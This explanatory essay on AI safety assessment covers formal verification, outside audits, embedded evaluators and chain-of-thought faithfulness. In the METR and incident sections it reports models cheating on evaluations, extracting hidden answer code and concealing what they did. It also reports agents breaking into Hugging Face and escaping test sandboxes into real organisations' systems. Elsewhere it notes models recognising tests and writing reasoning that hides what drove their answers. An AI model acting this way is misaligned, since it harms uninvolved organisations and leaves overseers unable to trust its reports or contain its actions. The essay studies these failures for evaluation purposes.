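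Tests with planted flaws only measure how well people find the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. AISI says that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model in its Astra test, but that a full assessment also requires spotting failures no earlier model has shown. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls this an urgent and open technical question.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

If searching for a failure can never rule it out, an alternative is to prove that it cannot happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call such approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. They compare them to bridge building, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s fell down within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

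The approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that others can check.

For example, consider a self-driving trolley that carries medicines round a hospital. The specification is that the trolley must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model makes four assumptions:

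- The trolley's sensors detect anyone within 10 metres.
- The brakes start to work half a second after the sensors detect someone.
- The brakes then slow the trolley by 2 metres per second every second.
- Nobody approaches at more than 2 metres per second, a brisk walk.

At 3 metres per second, the trolley travels 1.5 metres before the brakes start to work and another 2.25 metres while they stop it. This takes 2 seconds, during which a person can walk 4 metres towards it. The total is 7.75 metres, less than the 10 metres available, so the trolley always stops in time. At 4 metres per second, the same calculation gives 11 metres, and the proof fails. The verifier can therefore approve any command that keeps the trolley at or below 3 metres per second and brakes when somebody comes within 10 metres.

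The proof covers every possible approach by a person that fits the assumptions, without testing individual cases. Nobody needs to understand the AI that plans the trolley's route, because the verifier only has to check its commands. The hospital could therefore replace the route planner with a new version and keep the same proof. This is an advantage over the rule of three, under which testing has to start again from zero after every update. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly expect the effort of developing good specifications and verification methods to be spread over many systems.

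Ordinary tests and automated red teaming do not provide this kind of guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They put one form of automated red teaming at level 4 and say strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

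### Errors in the world model and the specification

The trolley can still hit someone even if its proof is correct. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the distance it needs to stop at 3 metres per second rises from 7.75 to 13 metres. A child might run, or a nurse might step out of a doorway 2 metres ahead. The specification may also omit something important, so that a trolley parked across a fire exit still meets it.

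Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the trolley makes ten decisions a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and ε is one in a million. The proof then guarantees only a 75% chance of getting through the shift without breaking the specification. The true chance is probably much higher, since most wet floors don't lead to a collision, but the proof can't show that.

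If ε were one in a billion, the guarantee would rise to 99.97%. By the rule of three, supporting that value of ε from observation alone would require 3 billion steps without an error in the world model, or about five weeks of continuous driving by 100 trolleys. That is feasible for a trolley in a corridor, but it would be much harder for a model of city traffic and harder still for a model of patients.

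Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is sensible, but the guarantee could become too weak to be useful.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be working in a world that can be modeled. This answers the objection only for some dangers. A triage adviser can kill a patient through ignorance, without being able to model the world. And a powerful AI might model the world well, but in a form that no person could read or check.

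Their most persuasive reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. An average error rate also depends on assumptions, but they aren't listed with the figure. The hospital's managers can read the assumptions listed for the trolley and point out that the cleaners mop the corridor every morning.

Writing a specification may be harder than building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is very difficult to express formally, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute can fail when a capable system optimises for it. For example, if the specification for a triage adviser limited only missed emergencies, the adviser could meet it by sending everybody to hospital.

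They suggest several ways round this. Engineers may be able to specify that a driverless car as a whole avoids collisions, even if nobody can define what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Developers could start with narrower guarantees, such as DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. AI systems might help to write and criticise specifications, and to produce the proofs, which take a lot of skilled work even for simple software. When they published the proposal in 2024, much of this was a research plan rather than a working method.

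Their examples vary widely in difficulty. For a driverless car, they propose a ranked set of driving rules, models of particular traffic situations, and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. For a medical diagnosis system, they propose a world model of the human body and of outside causes of disease, and a specification that calls for precise diagnosis and effective treatment. Nobody has a model of the body that could support a proof that the system meets that specification.

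A limited guarantee might still be possible for the triage adviser. If patients reported symptoms by ticking boxes, a developer could prove that anyone who ticked both "chest pain" and "short of breath" would be told to go to an emergency department. If patients typed their own words, the system would first have to classify "a bit of tightness" as chest pain. The proof would not cover that step, so the developer would still need to check it with ordinary tests and worst-case searches.

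Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to check, while running, for signs that its world model is wrong, and to switch to a simple backup if it finds any. The trolley can just stop. A car on a motorway needs a more careful plan, since stopping there may be dangerous. The triage adviser could pass the patient to a nurse, if the hospital still has one on duty.

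## Adversarial testing by outside parties

When a developer tests its own system, it chooses the attacks, decides when to stop, and picks which results to publish. These choices can make a system look safer than it is, even if no one lies. Suppose the triage adviser has a dangerous flaw, and any one test has an even chance of finding it. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes only the most favourable, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) that the published test missed the flaw.

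Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer's assessment of itself is insufficient for two reasons. First, its staff cannot foresee every risk, and people who work closely together tend to suppress their doubts. Second, the company wants to release the product, so its safety team may come under pressure to test less or approve early. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work.

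Many AI developers have not committed even to internal audits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and seven got 0% for the role they gave to internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

In-house tests are still useful because the developer knows the system best and can test it earliest. Third-party tests are more credible, but outside testers usually know less about the system. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that, before release, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety issues, which the developers then fixed.

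### From contract to publication

When an outside team agrees to test the triage adviser, the contract states which harms the team will look for, which versions it will see, how long it has, and who may publish the results. The contract should also forbid the developer from keeping the team's questions or training on them without permission.

Before starting, the testers write down what will count as a failure, such as telling someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. This stops them from changing the definition once they have seen the results. They also check that they are testing the version patients will use, with the same instructions and filters.

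The outside testers then try to make the system fail. They might start with weaknesses known from other models and then improvise, playing a patient who downplays their pain or one who keeps rewording the question. They repeat the tests with the filters off.

The developer sees a draft and can correct factual errors or ask the testers to remove details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the testers to record the developer's objections so that readers can judge how well the testers answered them. They also want each report to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, for example when the developer replaces the model.

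According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access to AI systems than ordinary users, and those who had more usually worked under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately.

### What testers can learn from each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the tester examine and alter the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access gives the tester information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

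*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But testers who can only send queries have to guess which ones are worth trying.

White-box access makes the search much more efficient. Suppose a tester wants a 20-word phrase that, when added to a patient's message, makes the adviser recommend staying at home. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are a million ways to change one word of the phrase (20 × 50,000). A tester limited to queries has to try them one at a time. A tester with white-box access can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes in the input would affect the answer. One calculation gives a rough ranking of all million changes, so the tester can try only the most promising.

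Phrases found this way often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can get part of the same advantage by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If a tester cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. However, the tester's method may have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect. Access to the internals also lets testers retrain a model to bring out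 hidden abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Company documents help testers decide where to look. If the records show that every clinician who wrote training cases for the triage adviser worked in a city hospital, the testers might try farm injuries. They can also see what the developer has already covered by reading its test results.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its decision records, its use of computing power and its staff's accounts of how decisions are made. Otherwise an audit can be right about the public product while missing a riskier system elsewhere. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was not a public product. They propose four levels of assurance:

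| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, many documents, staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
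| 3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to become achievable during the year. The other two still needed technical research. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

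### Conditions of independence

Deep access is of limited value if the tester has reasons to go easy on the developer, the most obvious being money. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses exposed failures by their auditors, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a motive to be lenient.

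In other fields, people may doubt an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies they audit. One possibility is a common fund that all developers pay into.

A company that picks its own tester can look for a lenient one, or a competent one that knows little about the product's main danger. Even an impartial body choosing the tester will have trouble finding one with no ties to the industry, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but let specialists with declared holdings assist.

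The testers' right to publish matters as much as the choice of tester. If the developer of the triage adviser hires five outside teams and can suppress any report it dislikes, it again has a 97% chance of a clean result. The developer could avoid suspicion of doing this by announcing each test before it begins and letting the testers publish whatever they find.

A short test can also favour the developer. Testers who receive the adviser a week before release may have time for only the standard attacks, and the developer will be reluctant to postpone the launch if they ask for longer. The contract should therefore allow extra time when the testers find something unexpected.

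### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

An independent tester still has to make choices that affect the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

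GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
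|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose that 20 tasks would each take a person 16 hours, and that a model solves 6 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (6 ÷ 20), 43% if the tester leaves those tasks out (6 ÷ 14), and 60% if cheating counts as success (12 ÷ 20). The time horizon is less than 16 hours under the first two rules and more than 16 hours under the third. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate's interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

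None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. A company deciding whether to trust the model with its accounts might care more about how often the model cheats than about the time horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so the outside assessment depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

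The contract also limited METR's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

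METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, including its attempts to conceal what it had done. If a later model appears to behave better, outsiders will need to know whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

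### Tests that caused harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

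At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had reached three organisations and that the misconfigured evaluations went back to April. Outside testers can make similar mistakes, as AISI's disclosure about its own cyber test showed.

Proposals for secure testing have mostly focused on protecting the developer's secrets. These incidents show that a test also has to protect people who have nothing to do with it. At a minimum, someone who didn't build the test environment should try to get out of it before the test begins. During the test, someone should watch the agents and have the authority to stop them. If an agent does get out, the tester should immediately tell anyone who may be affected.

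The conditions should also be no more dangerous than the test requires. Testers do not need an internet connection to check whether the triage adviser misses heart attacks, for example. They might need one to find out what an attacker could do with a model, and they should then have to justify the added risk to somebody outside the project.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Late tests also miss dangers from models used inside the developer and weaknesses in how its staff monitor them. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo's business is testing models, and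 it was preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on this one contract, but it might still hesitate to publish something that embarrassed a business partner.

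METR's appointment raises fewer doubts of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

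In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell an embedded evaluator less.

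On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice and noted that OpenAI had appointed them voluntarily. But he argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, and hoped it would be a step towards that access.

Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report the results publicly. For example, a company might claim that its monitors cover every agent it runs internally. An evaluator could disprove this by finding one unmonitored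 agent, and the public could then see whether the company corrected the problem.

### Security, cost and false reassurance

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. A leak could ruin the company commercially, or give criminals a powerful model without its safeguards.

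Casper and colleagues reply that testers can study a model without taking a copy, either by running their tools through a remote connection that blocks downloads or by working in a secure room at the company's offices. International inspectors already visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle secrets under contracts with penalties for disclosure. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire, may be a greater risk than auditors.

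Remote access has not fully solved the problem, because some calculations that look harmless could let a tester reconstruct parts of the model. Somebody therefore has to settle disputes about what testers may run. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

Whether outside testing costs too much depends on how widely the system is used. A $500,000 annual test would add 5 cents to each of the triage adviser's 10 million yearly uses. The same test would add $25 per use to a hospital's own tool with 20,000 uses a year. Small developers may need cheaper tests of narrower claims, or a shared test of the model that several of them build on. A company that pays for thorough testing is also at a disadvantage if its rivals do not, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues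 want nearly all frontier developers to take part.

Qualified testers are also scarce. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team of six could not audit a frontier developer. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

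A small team can still find common problems by sampling. If 1% of a company's test runs contain a certain kind of misconduct, reading 300 runs chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If only one run in 10,000 contains it, the chance drops to about 3%. Both figures hold only if the evaluators choose the sample themselves and recognise misconduct when they see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists for subjects such as biology, which would make better use of the available experts. Several of these authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they too have an interest in more testing, but they also have experience of what it requires.

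More testers would not remove the danger of false reassurance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A clean result from an outside test might then do harm by leading a hospital to drop its own checks.

Leaving all the testing to developers would not help, because a model can recognise their tests too. Testers can reduce the danger by stating how long they looked, what access they had and what they were looking for. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, testers with query access found no evidence after three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A hospital that reads the full conclusion can see that it does not cover how the system handles chest pain.

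## Whether a model reaches decisions the way people do

Even a thorough outside test shows only how a system behaved on the cases tested. Evidence about how the system reaches its decisions might also help predict its behaviour in untested cases. A teacher who sees a child get ten sums right will expect the eleventh to be right if she thinks the child is adding, but not if she thinks the child has memorised the answers.

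The argument from reasoning correspondence applies this idea to AI:

1. Tests cover only a small share of the cases a system will meet.
2. On the tested cases, the model uses the considerations that people use and combines them as people do.
3. It will also do so on untested cases.
4. People who reason in this way would reach acceptable decisions on those cases.
5. The model will therefore probably reach acceptable decisions on them too.

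The argument depends mostly on step 3. Without it, a match between the model's reasoning and people's is evidence only about the tested cases. Step 4 is also open to dispute, because moral competence requires more than correspondence. The considerations must also be the morally relevant ones.

If the argument works, it saves a great deal of testing. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) used data from an earlier study in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in four attributes with three possible values each, which makes 81 kinds of patient and 3,240 possible pairs. Each participant gave about 383 usable answers, covering at most 12% of the pairs. But if a participant gives each value a score and chooses the patient with the higher total, those 12 scores are enough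 to work out the answer to every pair.

### How 20 people chose between kidney patients

People's decisions are not always this tidy. In interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and explain their choices between pairs of patients. The patients differed in attributes such as the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list and number of dependants.

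Ten participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought child dependants mattered only if they were young.

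Researchers who model moral judgements often use a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. Such a model assumes that a second dependant counts for as much as the first and that a dependant counts for the same whatever the patient's age, but the interviews contradict both assumptions.

Participants also disagreed with each other. Between one pair of patients, 12 chose the first and 8 the second. One participant decided by the years of life gained, while another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose by waiting time. Others gave each patient points.

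Some participants had no settled process for a model to match. Four changed their minds during the interview, including one who said a patient's working hours should not matter but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Most wanted human oversight of any AI system, and one worried that a system would rank patients differently because it did not share their thought process.

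### A model that edits and then compares

Cousins and colleagues designed a kind of model that can represent rules like these. It works in two stages. An editing rule first turns each attribute into a score, and may ignore the attribute, apply a threshold or give less credit for each extra unit. The model then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

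Here Aᵢ is patient A's value for attribute i, such as two dependants, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that attribute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between the totals into a probability. With the most common curve, the logistic, equal totals give 50% and a lead of 1.1 points gives 75%. A linear model is the special case in which every editing rule multiplies the value by a fixed weight.

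Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from four axioms, or basic assumptions about how someone chooses:

- **Complementarity:** The order of the patients makes no difference. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, they choose B over A 30% of the time.
- **Weak transitivity:** The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A against B and B against C. With the logistic curve, 75% and 75% give 90%, because two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1.
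- **Codomain span:** For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability. This is a technical condition that the proof needs.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** The effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The last axiom excludes people who consider dependants only when the patient is young. Cousins and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version, in which some attributes can set the context for others. The formula stays the same, except that the editing rules can vary with the context.

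The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on the 30% of that person's answers held back from fitting. The simulated people were five programs following rules like those from the interviews.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
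| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model and the linear model were almost equally accurate for real people, so there is little reason to think from these scores that one is closer to how people decide. The two-stage model did better on the simulated people, and the researchers could check that it had recovered their rules because they had written those rules themselves. That is encouraging, but the simulated people followed the kind of rule the model was designed to find, and no one can check the model against a real person's reasoning in the same way.

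The two-stage model gives a fuller description. For one participant, it showed that having one dependant rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one, and that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependants. The linear model captured neither pattern. Its accuracy was still close to the two-stage model's, at 76% against 78%, a gap well within the variation between test runs. A researcher could show the participant the fuller description and ask whether it was right.

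### A patient with five dependants

Two rules for allocating kidneys can do equally well on a test and then disagree on other cases, like the retrained models that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Suppose Maria gives a patient one point for each decade of life gained and half a point for having dependants, regardless of how many. A linear model trained on her choices gives one point per decade and 0.4 points per dependant.

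The test uses patients who have zero, one or two dependants and would gain one, two or three decades, the same ranges as in Study One. This gives nine kinds of patient and 36 pairs. The linear model makes the same choice as Maria in 33 of them. In the other three, both patients would gain the same number of decades, but one has two dependants and the other has one, so Maria tosses a coin. Any model will match a coin toss half the time on average, so the linear model and a perfect copy of Maria's rule would both average about 96% (34.5 ÷ 36).

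Then a patient with five dependants arrives.

| | Five dependants, one decade gained | One dependant, two decades gained | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Second patient |
| Linear model | 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | First patient |

Nobody could have foreseen this case from the test results, because any weight per dependant between 0 and 0.5 fits the 36 pairs equally well. With a weight of 0.1, the linear model would reach the same decision as Maria about this patient, and would go wrong only when one patient had over ten more dependants than the other.

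A two-stage model would not solve the problem by itself. With enough answers it would learn scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for zero, one and two dependants, but no score for five. But the equal scores for one and two suggest a yes-or-no rule, so a researcher would know to ask Maria about larger families.

### Language models and the same kind of choice

Large language models are far more complicated internally than the models in these studies, and developers do not usually train them to copy one person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took kidney choices that people had made in earlier studies and gave them to nine language models from 2024 and 2025.

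The language models reliably chose as people did when one patient was better on every attribute, but when attributes conflicted, most of the models often chose the patient most people rejected. The models combined the attributes differently from people. In one experiment, 289 people compared patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. People generally put age first, but they might still prefer an older patient to a young one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

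Step 3 has to rule out this kind of failure. An assessor who varied only age, or only drinking, would have found that the models mostly agreed with people, and might have expected them to also agree on harder cases.

The language models were also more decisive than people. People chose the less popular patient in about 17% of answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of tossing a coin, the models seldom took it.

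Training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to toss coins, but they didn't learn which cases make people hesitate. More than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

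Dickerson and colleagues caution that their scenarios leave out the medical and legal constraints on real allocation, and that most of the human data comes from Western, educated populations.

### What written reasoning reveals

An assessor can ask a person for their reasons, and many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it accurately reflects the model's computation. An assessor could read a faithful chain of thought to learn whether a model advising on kidney allocation considers only whether a patient has dependants, or also how many. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness as information from the question reaching the answer only through the written reasoning.

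Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

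These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a nurse who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

Even reasoning that leaves nothing out might not show which considerations mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped the model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change the chance of reaching the original answer, but the second raised it from about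 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained for the task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong and poorly when it was right. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematical problems, but the result is a problem for assessors, who mainly want to know whether a model got its right answers for the right reasons.

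A more direct test is to alter the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four ways to do this, developed by Lanham and colleagues: removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, rephrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, to test whether the written reasoning constrains what the model writes next. An assessor could change "two dependants" to "no dependants" in the kidney adviser's reasoning. If the adviser still chose the same patient in case after case, its choice probably did not depend on that sentence. But the model might also have noticed the error and corrected it internally without changing the text, which models sometimes do, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning.

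Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people monitor a model for problems, even if it does not fully reflect the model's computation. If the kidney adviser writes that it is ranking patients by postcode, the hospital should investigate. But the argument from correspondence works only if the text shows that the model is reasoning properly, which is much harder to establish.

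### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also compare the text with the model's internal activity. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could, so the answer was in effect settled while the text still read as though it were not.

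The text was more informative on difficult questions that took several steps. When a model wrote that it had changed its mind, the probes nearly always showed a large internal shift somewhere in the same response. Boppana and colleagues also found that stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

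None of this shows whether choosing between two patients is more like recalling a fact or solving a multi-step problem. To find out how the kidney adviser treats dependants, an assessor could train one probe to detect whether a patient has any and another to detect how many. A successful probe would show only that the information is present in the model, so the assessor would then have to alter each signal and see whether the adviser's choice changed. If only the yes-or-no signal affected the choice, that would be better evidence of how the adviser would treat a patient with five dependants than any number of its decisions about patients with fewer.

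But a different part of the network might determine the decision when the input is unusual, so the assessor may have to examine many parts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares internal activity with written reasoning across a network's layers. It found signs of unfaithful reasoning in how information moved through the network, rather than in any single layer.

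### Objections and replies

A model that reasons the way people do may repeat their mistakes. A system that reasoned exactly like the triage nurses Sax and colleagues studied would misjudge urgency as often as the nurses did. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed hoped that AI would be more objective than they were, since being a parent, for example, might bias them towards patients with dependants.

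A defender can reply that the model should match how people would reason at their best. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe this kind of ideal, and acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate them. But someone then has to decide which violations are mistakes. Treating five dependants the same as one might look careless, yet the participant who considered only whether someone had dependants had thought about it and gave a reason.

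People reason differently from each other, so a public system cannot match everyone. Developers could model each person separately and then combine the results, but the combination may not resemble anybody's reasoning. Suppose three people rank three patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no scoring of the patients can reproduce the majority's choices.

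Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue and try to agree on a policy. A developer could then compare the model's reasoning with that policy. Having a written policy would make the reasoning easier to check, but a match would not show that the model thinks the way people do.

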